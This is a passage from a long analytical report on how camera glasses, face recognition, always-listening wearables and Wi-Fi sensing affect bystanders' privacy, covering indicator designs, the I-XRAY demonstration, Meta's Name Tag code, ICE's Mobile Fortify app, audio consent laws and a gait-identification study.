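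The rule is easy to evade. Some camera apps make no sound, and phones bought abroad may not follow it. South Korean police recorded more than 6,000 cases of illegal filming in 2017, thirteen years after the standard was introduced, although many offenders used hidden cameras instead of phones. The sound did not stop determined offenders. It may have deterred casual ones, but nobody knows how many cases there would have been without it.

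Phone owners have pressed to end the shutter-sound rule, complaining that the sound wakes babies and embarrasses them in libraries, and that phones in most other countries have no such restriction. When South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission polled about 3,800 people in 2023, roughly 85 percent wanted owners to be able to choose whether their phones make the sound. Owners hear it every time they take a photo, but a woman it protects may never learn that it deterred a man from secretly photographing her. Wang and Yi found a similar division over glasses, with 72 percent of bystanders and 59 percent of wearers wanting an audible alert.

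Meta has rejected an alert sound for its glasses. It argues that a sound loud enough to notify bystanders reliably would be impractical, and that a blinking light is an appropriate warning, according to Biometric Update and Fortune. Swierczynski replies that the refusal leaves bystanders to look out for themselves. An expert interviewed by Fortune criticized such safeguards more generally: "They're not making it safe for the people around the consumer."

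Meta is right that no tolerable sound would carry across a crowded bar. Frequent sounds would also burden a blind wearer who asks the AI assistant dozens of times a day to describe what is in front of him. One wearer interviewed by Wang and Yi called an audible announcement "so awkward". But Meta's light doesn't reach everyone either, so limited reach is an odd reason to reject a sound. The sound would work best at conversational distance, which is where the pickup artists stand when they film women. A click as loud as the man's voice would alert the woman when she most needs it, and she could leave before he had much footage to post.

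Even people who notice that a camera is on may not stop it. One of the camera-glasses wearers Wang and Yi interviewed asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?" When Wang and Yi described someone recording with camera glasses, 52 to 80 percent of bystanders, depending on the place, said they would avoid the camera, and 26 to 51 percent said they would ask the wearer to stop. People probably act less boldly than they predict. In Portnoff's separate online survey, 19 people had seen their own webcam light come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 of them took it for normal behavior or a mistake.

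### Covers over the lens

A physical shutter lets people see that a camera is inactive. *Beyond LED status lights* (Koelle, Wolf and Boll, 2018) studied how body-worn cameras should notify the people around them. According to Bukhari and colleagues, participants strongly preferred shutters to status lights because a visibly covered lens reassured them more that the camera was not recording. An unlit light can mean that the camera is off, the light is broken, or the sun is too bright, whereas a closed cover means only that the lens is blocked. *Tangible Privacy*, by Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues, makes a similar case for home cameras and voice assistants, whose settings visitors cannot access.

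Do, Park and colleagues (2021) surveyed 200 webcam users for *Smart Webcam Cover*, and 61.5 percent sometimes forgot to put the lens cover back after using the camera. They designed a thin film that covers the lens by default and closes again when the camera is not in use. *Smart Webcam Cover* tested the idea by showing a video of it to 20 people, who did not use it themselves. Automatic closing would matter more on glasses, because a wearer who forgets to cover the lens exposes other people instead of himself. But if software opens and closes the film, bystanders still have to trust the software, and they need to be close enough to inspect a lens a few millimeters wide.

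### Signals from the bystander

Other systems let bystanders ask for privacy. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025) describes one that runs on an ordinary phone and blurs the faces of people who object, before the phone stores or sends anything. A bystander can object by swiping a hand across her face, wearing a small light that blinks a code, or carrying a radio tag. The system compares distances to check that each signal comes from the person whose face it would blur. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou tested every combination of signal and conditions 20 times per person. The table gives the share of attempts in which the system responded correctly under normal indoor light.

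| Signal | Standing 3 meters away | Standing 10 meters away | Six people moving, 2 to 6 meters away | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand swipe | 90% | Out of range | 82.5% | 0.15 to 0.3 seconds |
| Blinking light | 95% | 85% | 82% | 0.6 to 0.75 seconds |
| Radio tag | 95% | 95% | 90% | About 2 seconds |

Bright light reduced the blinking beacon's accuracy at 10 meters to 65 percent. The researchers describe that condition as a sunny day outdoors, but it was only 1,000 lux. Direct sunlight is many times brighter, so the beacon would probably do worse on a beach. With six people moving, the swipe detector changed somebody's blurring without a valid signal in about 9 percent of trials. The phone could not keep up with eight or more faces in view, because finding and blurring them used all of its graphics capacity.

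These results are respectable for a prototype, and the delay is short enough to protect most of a video. The bigger problem is that the bystander has to start the process. Swiping a hand across her face helps only if she knows someone is filming, so the gesture depends on the indicator it was meant to improve on. A tag could avoid that, but she would need to buy and carry it, and every maker of camera glasses would need to honor it. None of the wearers Wang and Yi interviewed chose gestures as suitable protection in public places, and one said that they shifted the burden "to the victim". Swierczynski makes the same objection.

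### Automatic limits on capture

Automatic blurring requires no effort from bystanders. Gao and colleagues describe BystandAR, a system that ran on Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset. It used the wearer's gaze and voice to identify the people the wearer was interacting with, and masked everyone else. In a test with 16 people, it protected 98 percent of the bystanders and left 96 percent of the people the wearer was interacting with visible.

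Blurring the faces of people the wearer isn't interacting with works well for those in the background of a video. But looking at someone and talking to her doesn't show that she has agreed to appear. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou give the example of a wearer who asks a stranger for directions and whose system then leaves the stranger's face uncovered. A pickup artist looks at and talks to the woman he is filming throughout, so such a system would blur the passersby and show her face.

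Blurring everyone by default would also cover the person in front of the lens, but it would take time and battery life. Gao and colleagues tested SITARA, a system that restores a face only with consent, on a small computer standing in for the glasses. Protecting a ten-second clip took 13.7 seconds, or 22.9 with all its functions, and used 1.7 to 2.8 times as much energy as recording alone. Faster chips would help. A related study of 18 people suggested that protection by default could reassure bystanders but frustrate wearers, so a company that sells to wearers has little reason to provide it. The person being filmed also can't see whether her face is blurred, and her voice, uniform or workplace can identify her anyway.

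In Wang and Yi's interviews, a system that switches the camera off in sensitive places such as changing rooms received the highest ratings for privacy protection, averaging 6.8 out of 7 from ten researchers and designers and 6.0 from ten experienced wearers. Bystanders don't have to do anything for it to work, but satellite positioning cannot distinguish between floors of a building, and someone has to decide which places are sensitive.

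MeMic, a wearable recorder also described by Gao and colleagues, limits sound capture in a similar way by keeping its microphone off until it senses the vibration of the wearer's own voice. It also has a visible indicator. In a survey, 150 people who watched videos of MeMic preferred it to continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear. The researchers also ran a short technical test of the hardware on 12 people. The device has to touch a part of the body that vibrates with speech, and it still records anyone who talks while the wearer is talking.

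## Face recognition in glasses, from a student project to Meta's NameTag

A bystander who notices the recording light on a pair of glasses still can't tell from it what software will do with her picture. Software can now often identify her from a single frame, while the wearer appears only to glance at her.

### How software puts a name to a face

Face recognition takes four steps:

1. The software finds each face in a picture and crops it.
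2. It converts the face into a *face template*, a list of numbers. A neural network does this after training on a great many photographs, until it gives similar lists to pictures of one person and dissimilar lists to pictures of different people. In the code that Meta prepared for its glasses, each template has 2,048 numbers, according to EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.
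3. It compares the new template with every template in a stored set and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If the best score is above a threshold, it reports the name stored with that template. Otherwise it reports no match.

Loosening the threshold causes more false matches, in which the software gives a stranger someone else's name. Tightening it makes the software miss more people who are in the set, especially in dark, blurred or sideways pictures, which glasses often take when the wearer is walking.

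The right threshold depends on the size of the set, because every additional face is another chance for a mistake. If pictures of two different people pass the threshold at a rate *f*, a stranger who is not among the *N* faces in the set gets a wrong name with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. At a rate of one in a million, that is about 1 percent for a set of 10,000 faces. For 10 million faces, the software finds an average of ten false matches per stranger, and nearly all of them get a wrong name.

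| Faces in the set | Strangers who get a wrong name, at one false match per million comparisons | False match rate that would keep wrong names to 1% of strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 million | Practically all | 1 in 20 billion |

Misidentifying even 1 percent of strangers can be too much. If a wearer's glasses store 10,000 faces and he passes 300 strangers and one person whose face is stored, about three of the four names he gets will be wrong.

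The formula treats all pairs of strangers as equally alike, but siblings and lookalikes pass the threshold much more often. Many systems have also made more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others. A system may therefore misidentify the same few people repeatedly.

### Two students and a face search engine

In the fall of 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that anyone could already buy or look up most of what they needed to identify strangers through glasses. Their project, I-XRAY, sent video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to software that picked out faces and passed them to PimEyes, a commercial search engine that finds matching faces in pictures on the web. If those pictures led to a name, the software looked it up in public databases. *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024) reports that the coding took four days.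 The results could include a person's address, phone number, relatives and part of a Social Security number, according to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*.

The students could have used another camera but chose Meta's glasses because, in their words, "they look almost indistinguishable from regular glasses". Search engines and databases had already removed most of the work of identifying a stranger, much as online court records removed the trip to the records office. I-XRAY combined these tools with glasses, which also removed the visible cue of a phone pointed at the stranger's face.

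In the students' video, Ardayfio greets a woman at a subway station by name and suggests that they met through a local charity. She agrees, smiles and gets up to shake his hand, although they have never met. WBUR (2025) reports that a young man told a passenger boarding a train at Harvard Square that he recognized him, and mentioned his work. The doors closed before the passenger could ask how the young man knew him, and he found out from the video a month later.

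When someone knows their name and where they volunteer, people normally take it as a sign that they have met. I-XRAY let a stranger fake that sign. The woman at the station had no reason to be suspicious, and she responded as most polite people would.

A demonstration video shows that a method can work, but not how often it does. PimEyes searches a very large set of pictures, so some of its matches are probably wrong. A wearer should be able to catch the worst errors by comparing the pictures it finds with the person in front of him, but he may not check.

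Nguyen and Ardayfio did not release their code. They took a month to decide whether to post the video, then published it with instructions for opting out of PimEyes and similar services. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* points out that they had built a tool that big technology companies had declined to release because of the danger. Ardayfio defended the publicity by arguing that the tens of millions of people who now knew about such a tool far outnumbered those who might misuse it.

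That comparison leaves out how much each person gains or suffers. One stalker can ruin a woman's life, while most viewers learned something they could do little about. Those who opted out gained some protection, but the students conceded that other search engines might not let people opt out. The project is easier to defend on the grounds that its parts were already available and that almost nobody the students had talked to beforehand had heard of PimEyes.

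### What Meta put in its app

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had been discussing face recognition for its glasses since early 2025, under the internal name Name Tag. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wanted the feature to set the glasses apart from competitors and make their AI assistant more useful. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) describes two versions that engineers considered. One would recognize only people connected with the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram.

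The first version might compare a passerby with a few hundred faces and the second with many millions, so the second would need a much stricter threshold to avoid returning wrong names. The second version would also make the glasses work like a more convenient I-XRAY.

An internal Meta document proposed launching the feature during "a dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack the company would be busy with other concerns. In March, 64 organizations quoted that phrase in a letter to Meta, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). They objected that the feature would harm even people who did not use Meta's products, had not consented to it or did not know about it. According to Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*, Meta responded to the early reports by saying that its competitors offered such a product and it did not.

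On June 4, WIRED reported that it had found face recognition code in the Meta AI app, which connects the glasses to the wearer's phone. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the app was on 50 million phones. Meta had added core components as early as January but had not enabled the feature, according to Android Authority's *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026). The code could convert faces from the glasses into templates and compare them with a set stored on the phone. When the software didn't recognize a face, such as a stranger's, it cropped and indexed the picture and stored it on the phone for later processing, according to PetaPixel.

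EFF examined the code independently and confirmed that it was there. It also reported a test by another researcher, who connected a phone to a computer in a mode meant for developers and added a face to the app's set by hand. The glasses then detected that face whenever it came into view. This is good evidence that the matching worked, but it doesn't show how accurate the matching is with many faces or in poor light.

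Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, declined to explain how the system worked, saying "the feature does not exist". Meta had already written and distributed working software for it, though no customer could use it. The company did not answer when asked whether it had created face profiles for the system or would ever send strangers' pictures to its servers.

An update on June 5 removed the code, the "Person recognized" alerts and the databases, according to EFF. Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report, and Stone said the company had made no final decision. Some of the code had come from Rank One Computing, which also supplies face recognition to American government agencies. Meta's license with Rank One remained active, according to Biometric Update.

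A month later, Social Media Today reported on an interview in which Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was exploring glasses that would recognize only people the wearer had met. He said the glasses would use data encrypted on the wearer's device, and Meta would keep no central database of faces. A Meta patent filing that appeared on August 13 takes a different approach. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a system that recognizes the people in view, saves a clip whenever one of them does something, such as picking up an object, and assembles a highlight reel of, for example, a dinner party.

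The filing may never lead to a product, but it shows that face recognition can also organize a record of other people's behavior. Meta's planned "super-sensing" glasses would take photographs every few seconds, and the company would not store the raw footage or let the wearer open it, according to *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Deleting the pictures would protect a bystander much less if the glasses had already recognized her, because a line of text could still record her name, the place and the time.

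### Immigration officers with phones

American immigration officers already identify people on the street with Mobile Fortify, an app that reporters revealed in June 2025. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) point a phone at someone, and the app compares the face with 200 million images. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the agency's user manuals, the app returns the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. A search can also bring up vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms.

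A February 2025 privacy analysis by the Department of Homeland Security describes the procedure. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, officers may photograph a person they encounter or that person's associates. If the face produces no match, they can photograph the person's fingerprints without touching them and search for those. Officers previously relied on fingerprint checks at fixed stations, according to Biometric Update, so the app removed the need to take someone there.

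People cannot decline the scan, and the department keeps the photographs, including those of American citizens, for 15 years, according to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The department has also prepared a version for local police who work with ICE. Its privacy document lists September 24, 2025, as the launch date, but the project was still described as in development when the agency's privacy office approved the document on September 25, according to Biometric Update.

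An officer who holds up a phone gives a clearer cue than someone wearing smart glasses, and the person being scanned often knows that something is happening. She still can't see what the officer is searching or what comes back, and the cue is of little use when she has no right to refuse. A bystander facing someone in smart glasses could walk away, but she doesn't know she has a reason to.

Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union called face recognition "notoriously unreliable" and its use on the street a "recipe for disaster", Biometric Update reported. Its reliability depends heavily on the set of images it searches. At a boarding gate, software can compare a cooperative traveler in good light with the few hundred people booked on a flight. At one false match per million comparisons, someone who isn't on a list of 300 passengers gets a wrong name about three times in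 10,000. An officer searching 200 million images would need a false match rate of about one in 20 billion to keep wrong names to 1 percent of the people missing from the database. Many of the images may show the same people, so the requirement could be less strict, but a photograph taken on a dark street makes it harder to meet.

The consequences of an error also differ, since a wrong name that would embarrass a wearer at a party may lead an officer to detain a citizen. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its allies pointed out in a November 2025 letter that airport officers check identity documents when there is a problem with a match. EPIC (2025) called on ICE to stop using the app in the field immediately.

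But the same letter argued that the practice would be "just as disturbing" even if the software never made a mistake, and predicted that it would discourage free expression (EPIC). More accurate software would answer Wessler's objection but strengthen this one, because it would recognize more of the people at a protest.

### What a glance used to leave alone

In Erving Goffman's account, strangers could look at each other because a look revealed so little. A stranger could see a woman's clothes, mood and companions, but couldn't learn her name by looking. Hundreds of people might see her in a day, but hardly any would know where to find her the next morning.

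American law has mostly taken this anonymity for granted. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court wrote that no one can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". This fits the public exposure rule, and it did little harm when only people who knew someone could identify her by her face. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Court held that police could not stop a man and make him identify himself without reasonable suspicion of a crime. An officer who can get a name from a photograph doesn't need to stop anyone, so that protection may not apply.

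In the days of the Kodak, a woman photographed by a man in a park could end the encounter by leaving. A man using I-XRAY could have her address before she reached the gate. She also couldn't tell from his behavior that he was identifying her, since he would look at her for a moment and then away, as civil inattention requires.

The loss of anonymity matters most in places where a person's presence is already revealing. EPIC (2026) warned regulators that wearers could identify people at protests, places of worship, support groups and medical clinics. A stranger outside a clinic could always see that a woman had gone in, but now he could also learn her name. In Ginsburg's argument about Antoine Jones's Jeep, the trips revealed little until a month of them was put together, but here a single sighting with a name attached can be enough.

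Even if anonymity in public is fairly recent, losing it to face recognition glasses is different from living without it in a village. A villager who recognizes a neighbor is usually recognizable himself, and he has to go on living beside her, which gives him some reason to behave. Glasses let the wearer identify people without being identified in return. The masked immigration agents with phones whom EFF mentions likewise learn people's names while hiding their own faces.

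A coalition of more than 70 groups wrote in April 2026 that people should not have to fear that stalkers, scammers and federal agents are "silently and invisibly" checking who they are (EPIC (2026)). If many people wore glasses with face recognition, others would be safest assuming that anyone in thick frames might know their name. Some would probably stay away from a protest or a clinic as a result, but nobody can yet measure how many because no company has sold the feature widely.

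### Recognizing only people who agreed

The case for face recognition in glasses is strongest for people who cannot recognize others unaided. Bosworth said blind people most often ask to know "who's in the room with me", meaning people they already know. He described a similar request from veterans with brain injuries, who may forget whom they are talking to and how they met. Ardayfio suggested helping people with Alzheimer's disease recognize their relatives. People with prosopagnosia, who can see a face but not recognize it, would benefit in the same way. Many others would like a reminder of who someone is at a party.

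Nguyen's idea of helping ambulance crews find the medical records of unidentified patients would, by contrast, require a database of everybody, since nobody knows in advance who will collapse.

Ariana Aboulafia, who leads a disability rights project at the Center for Democracy & Technology, doubts that blind users are Meta's main concern. She writes in *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) that Meta's memo proposed introducing the feature first at a conference for the blind and later to everyone. The American Foundation for the Blind says the glasses help disabled people "only by coincidence". The feature might still help blind people, whatever Meta's motives, and some already use other apps with face recognition. But blind people are also bystanders, and Aboulafia points out that they can't see the recording light.

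The most sympathetic uses involve people the wearer knows, so one compromise is to recognize only those who have agreed. This would also keep errors rare. With 200 faces in the set, the software would give a wrong name to about one stranger in 5,000. The low error rate matters to a blind wearer, who cannot check the name against the face.

Even under the compromise, the software has to compute a passerby's template without her consent to find out whether she is one of the 200. EFF found that Meta's code would do this with every new face in view. If the software deleted the template at once and kept no picture, she would lose very little, because nobody would learn her name or be able to recognize her later. Some people would still object on principle, and some biometric privacy laws may support their objection. Anonymity depends much more on what the software does after a failed match, and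 Meta's code kept the strangers' faces.

Bosworth's version also doesn't ensure that the person being recognized has agreed to it. The glasses would remember someone who had introduced himself, or whom the wearer had pointed out with words like "okay, this is David, remember this person". David may not know that the glasses have remembered him. A person who gives his name at a party is permitting much less than someone who lets another person's glasses recognize him for years.

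Agreement also gives people the least protection from those closest to them. A woman might let her husband add her face while they live together. If she later leaves him and moves to another city, his glasses could still recognize her in a crowd. According to Aboulafia, disabled people are disproportionately likely to experience stalking and violence from partners, so some of the people the feature is supposed to help would face this risk. To reduce it, the glasses would have to get permission directly from the person being recognized and let her withdraw it without the wearer's help.

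Even under strict rules of that kind, a bystander couldn't tell whether a pair of glasses recognized 200 friends, everyone on Instagram or nobody. Meta could change whom the glasses recognize with an app update, as it did in June without its customers having to do anything. The bystander would have to trust the company, the wearer and anyone who had modified the software.

For some purposes, the glasses would not need face recognition. A friend's phone could identify her by radio to the glasses of people she has chosen, so a blind wearer would know she is in the room without the glasses computing a face template of anyone. This would not help him tell which of two voices is hers, or work if she left her phone at home. But strangers would stay anonymous, and she could turn the signal off from her own phone.

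## Wearable recorders and Wi-Fi sensing, where there is no camera to see

A bystander who knows what Meta's smart glasses look like can watch for them and turn her face away from the camera. That won't help her with a wristband that records only sound, because a microphone needs no clear view of her and nobody has to point it. To keep it from capturing her words, she has to stop talking. Such a wristband is an example of *ambient sensing*, which is continuous capture by devices in the surroundings or on other people's bodies, with no visible act of recording.

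Startups introduced many of these recorders as pendants, pins and wristbands, and larger companies have bought some of the startups. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy Bee, whose $49.99 bracelet records and transcribes conversations all day and turns them into summaries and to-do lists, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening*. Meta bought Limitless, the maker of a recording pendant. Limitless (2025) says it has stopped selling the pendant and withdrawn its service from the European Union, the United Kingdom and five other countries. Friend, a pendant meant to be an AI companion, got a speaker in July 2026, according to Campbell's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* (2026).

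Apple could make the practice far more common. Its newest watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4, have two optional features that capture speech. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of nearby talk as text when the wearer presses a button twice. Siri Recap listens throughout the day, or at times and places the wearer chooses, and writes summaries of what people said. Both became available in a test version on November 3, 2026, according to *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026).

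### What the recorders keep

Amazon says that Bee processes conversations as they happen and never stores audio, and that only the customer can see the transcripts and summaries. Apple gives more detail about Siri Recap, which works in these steps:

1. The watch holds the sound in a sealed part of its chip that other software cannot read, then sends it, encrypted, to the wearer's iPhone.
2. The phone turns the speech into text and condenses the text to less than half its length, dropping filler words and anything that suggests tone.
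3. Apple's servers write a short summary from the condensed text and send it back. Apple says it cannot read the text and does not keep it.
4. The summary appears in an app on the wearer's devices. The wearer can set summaries to delete themselves after up to seven days, save them or export them to other apps.

Apple emphasizes that no recording exists for anyone to share or hand over. This gives people nearby some protection, because nobody can replay their voices or hear how angry they sounded. But people usually care more about what they said than how they sounded, and written notes are easier to search and forward than audio.

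Tape recorders have long been able to preserve a conversation, but listening to the tape took as long as the conversation itself. Suppose someone wearing a recorder is near four hours of talk a day, at 150 words a minute. The transcript would be 36,000 words long, about 120 printed pages, and few people would read that every night. AI can reduce each day's transcript to a few paragraphs, and the wearer can search months of these summaries for a name. The time it took to listen was a practical limit on recording everyday talk, and that limit has almost disappeared.

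A searchable record also outlasts the circumstances in which people spoke. When Meta bought Limitless, owners of the pendant had to accept new privacy terms or export and delete their data, according to TechInformed. The other people whose remarks were in the transcripts had no accounts through which to make that choice.

### An afternoon in a café

In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) describes chatting with a barista who did not know that Cox's watch was transcribing the conversation. About ten minutes later, the watch showed a summary that included how the barista had got a video game for less than the usual price. While Cox sat in a corner typing, the watch also summarized the barista's conversations with other customers, including the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox had not consciously heard these details.

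Apple says Siri Recap uses signals such as how long and how clearly people speak to favor the wearer's own conversations over those of passersby. That may work while the wearer is talking, but when he is silent, somebody else's conversation is the clearest one in the room. Over a holiday weekend, the watch also summarized a therapy session Cox's partner was having and parts of a phone call in another room. Apple designed the summaries to leave out financial data and some personal identifiers, but that wouldn't remove most of what people tell a therapist.

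Erving Goffman describes a polite visitor who cannot help overhearing a telephone call and gazes out of the window to show that he isn't listening. Cox really wasn't listening, but the watch took notes anyway, and the customers could not have known from his behavior that it was doing so.

The summaries can also be wrong. In *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation*, Tangermann (2026) describes a reviewer whose watch summarized TikTok videos as if they were events in her life. Because Apple does not label who is speaking, a summary could also attribute a stranger's remark to the wrong person, and the stranger could not correct notes she didn't know about.

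Live Rewind could help someone who is hard of hearing follow a conversation without asking people to repeat themselves, and someone with a failing memory might rely on the summaries.

Apple gives the people nearby a signal only for Live Rewind. The watch chimes, even on silent, and shows an animation and a microphone symbol. People hear the chime only after they have spoken the 15 seconds of speech that the watch captures, so it alerts them too late, as does the flash on Meta's glasses when the wearer takes a photograph. But the text disappears about half a minute after the display dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it. Siri Recap, which can run all day, gives the people nearby no cue, as Rijo points out, although the watch notifies the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops. Bee has a flashing green light, according to AI Directory, but a sleeve can easily hide a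 small light on the wrist.

### One café under two consent rules

American law mostly lets people photograph strangers in public, but it has long been stricter about recording their speech. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 generally forbids capturing a private conversation with a device and lets the speakers sue. Under its one-party rule, a person may record a conversation he takes part in, or one in which a participant has agreed beforehand, unless his purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. About a dozen states, including California, have an all-party rule, which requires everyone in a private conversation to agree.

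The federal act protects spoken words only if the speaker expects that nobody is capturing them and the circumstances justify that expectation, a test much like the one in *Katz*. California's rule excludes conversations that the participants could reasonably expect to be overheard or recorded. The table applies both rules to a wearer in a café who has told nobody about his watch.

| Conversation | Federal one-party rule | California's all-party rule |
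|---|---|---|
| The wearer talks quietly with a friend at his table | Lawful, because he takes part and consents | Unlawful without the friend's agreement, if they could reasonably expect privacy |
| The wearer chats with the barista across a busy counter | Lawful for the same reason | Uncertain, because others could easily overhear |
| The barista talks loudly with other customers | Probably lawful, because anyone nearby could hear | Probably lawful for the same reason |
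| Two strangers whisper at the next table | Unlawful if the wearer meant to capture it | Unlawful if the wearer meant to capture it |

The choice between the rules therefore matters mainly for conversations that the wearer joins. He cannot consent for the whispering strangers under either rule. His best defense would be that he meant to record only himself, and Apple's description of Siri Recap would support that claim.

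Apple's point that no recording exists may not settle the legal question. Rijo reports that lawyers in several states have asked whether the law still treats such a feature as listening in. The federal act forbids acquiring the contents of a conversation, and it defines "contents" to include any information about the conversation's substance or meaning. A summary seems to fit that definition, even if the device deletes the sound within seconds.

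Lawsuits have begun to test the consent rules, though mostly over note-taking software rather than wearables. In August 2025 Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in a federal court in California. He alleged that its software had recorded him in an online meeting although he had no Otter account, and that the company used such conversations to train its speech recognition. That November a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group. He alleged that it had recorded his appointment for an AI note-taking service without asking, and that his medical record falsely stated he had agreed. Both suits invoke California's all-party rule. Under a one-party rule, consent from the meeting's host or the doctor would probably have been enough.

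The company that supplies the AI may also count as an eavesdropper. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let callers proceed with claims that Google's AI had listened to their customer-service calls to other companies. She reasoned that a supplier is a third party to a call if it is able to use what it hears for its own purposes, whether or not it does. On that reasoning, Apple's design would help protect Apple, which says it cannot read the conversations. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) says the watch's owner is responsible for obeying the state laws.

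Cox (2026), in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features*, reports that New Hampshire's justice department is reviewing the watch's features and has contacted Apple. The Illinois attorney general's office invited consumers to file complaints, and California's did not respond.

Consent law gives bystanders more protection against audio recorders than they have against cameras, but strangers at the next table will rarely find out that they have a claim. The protection also depends on what people can reasonably expect. Cox writes that some people now assume someone is always recording them, and if that becomes a reasonable expectation in a café, California's rule will cover fewer conversations there. An audible signal before recording starts would help with both problems. People who hear it and keep talking have arguably consented, as callers do after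 a message that a company records its calls, and those who object can stop talking.

### How a body changes a radio signal

Wi-Fi sensing needs neither a camera nor a microphone. Some of a router's signal travels straight to a laptop, and the rest bounces off walls, furniture and people and arrives slightly later. Waves that arrive in step strengthen each other, while waves that arrive half a wavelength apart largely cancel. At 6 gigahertz, which newer routers use, the wavelength is 5 centimeters. A leg that moves a little over a centimeter toward the equipment can shorten a reflected path by 2.5 centimeters, enough to turn strengthening into canceling. Wi-Fi also spreads its signal over many slightly different frequencies, so a single step changes hundreds of measurements, each differently.

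Routers and devices already make such measurements to keep the connection working. In Wi-Fi 5 and later, a router with several antennas can aim its signal at a particular device, a technique called beamforming. The router sends a test signal, and the device reports how it arrived. These reports are unencrypted, so anyone in range with an ordinary Wi-Fi card can record them without the network's password. Nearly all modern Wi-Fi devices support this feedback, according to *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (2026), which uses it to fool security systems that recognize people or devices by their effect on the signal.

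Reports on the Wi-Fi signal between a router and a laptop reflect the space between them, so a person who walks through that space changes the reports even if she isn't carrying a phone. Researchers have used Wi-Fi signals to detect whether a room is occupied, count crowds and estimate how fast a person is breathing.

### 197 walkers in Karlsruhe

Todt, Morsbach and Strufe tested whether beamforming reports can also show who is walking (*BFId*, 2025). At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, they asked 197 people, mostly young adults, to walk back and forth along a set path near a router. Wi-Fi receivers stood in four positions, one of them in a neighboring room. Each person walked 40 lengths normally and 20 in each of four other ways: quickly, with a backpack, carrying a crate and through a turnstile. Because of technical failures, only 161 people's reports were usable.

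The researchers trained a neural network on 80 percent of the normal walks, each labeled with the person walking. One walk produced about 40 reports of 740 numbers each. Over many rounds, training adjusted the network to bring its predictions closer to the labels, until it predicted well. The researchers didn't specify which numbers mattered, and they still don't know exactly how a person's gait appears in them.

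On the remaining walks, the network identified the right person 99.5 percent of the time, compared with about 0.6 percent for guessing. It still recognized people reliably when they carried something or hurried, although its training included only their normal walks. Discarding some of the reports had little effect on accuracy.

The network might have reached such high accuracy by learning something about the room at the time of each session instead of the walkers, so the researchers tested it on recordings of the empty room made between participants. It picked the person who came just before or after in only about 2 percent of cases, which is good evidence that it was responding to the people. It may still have relied on clothes and shoes, since each person's training and test walks came from a single visit.

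The study also covered an unusually large number of people. Of 24 earlier identification systems that the researchers list, only one was tested on more than 50 people, and it was 80 percent accurate with 100. Those systems used a more detailed measurement that most Wi-Fi hardware doesn't make available. On the Karlsruhe walks, identification from that measurement was 82 percent accurate with the same kind of network.

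### From the laboratory to a building

The 99.5 percent applies to conditions that ordinary buildings seldom provide.

| Condition | Karlsruhe experiment | Ordinary café or office |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | 40 labeled walks from each person | Someone has to record and label people's walks without their help |
| Who might walk in | Only people the network had learned | Mostly strangers |
| Position of the devices | Fixed | Laptops and phones move |
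| Clothing | No baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels | Anything, and different every day |
| Network traffic | Heavy and steady, to produce about ten reports a second | Uneven |

Of the factors measured, the position of the devices affected accuracy the most. When the researchers trained the network on reports from one receiver and tested it on those from another, accuracy generally fell below 5 percent. Even when the two receivers were at the same spot but different heights, accuracy was at most just over 25 percent, whichever one was used for training. A system trained in one café would therefore probably fail in the next, and customers who move their laptops would disrupt it. It would work better with equipment that stays in place, such as a printer or a television.

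Strangers would cause a second problem, because the network had to match every walk to one of the 161 people it was trained on. If 400 people pass through a café in a day and the network was trained on 40 of them, it will misidentify the other 360. A practical system would need a way to reject strangers, as face recognition does with its threshold. Todt and colleagues did not test one, and they acknowledge that a large organization or a city would involve thousands of people.

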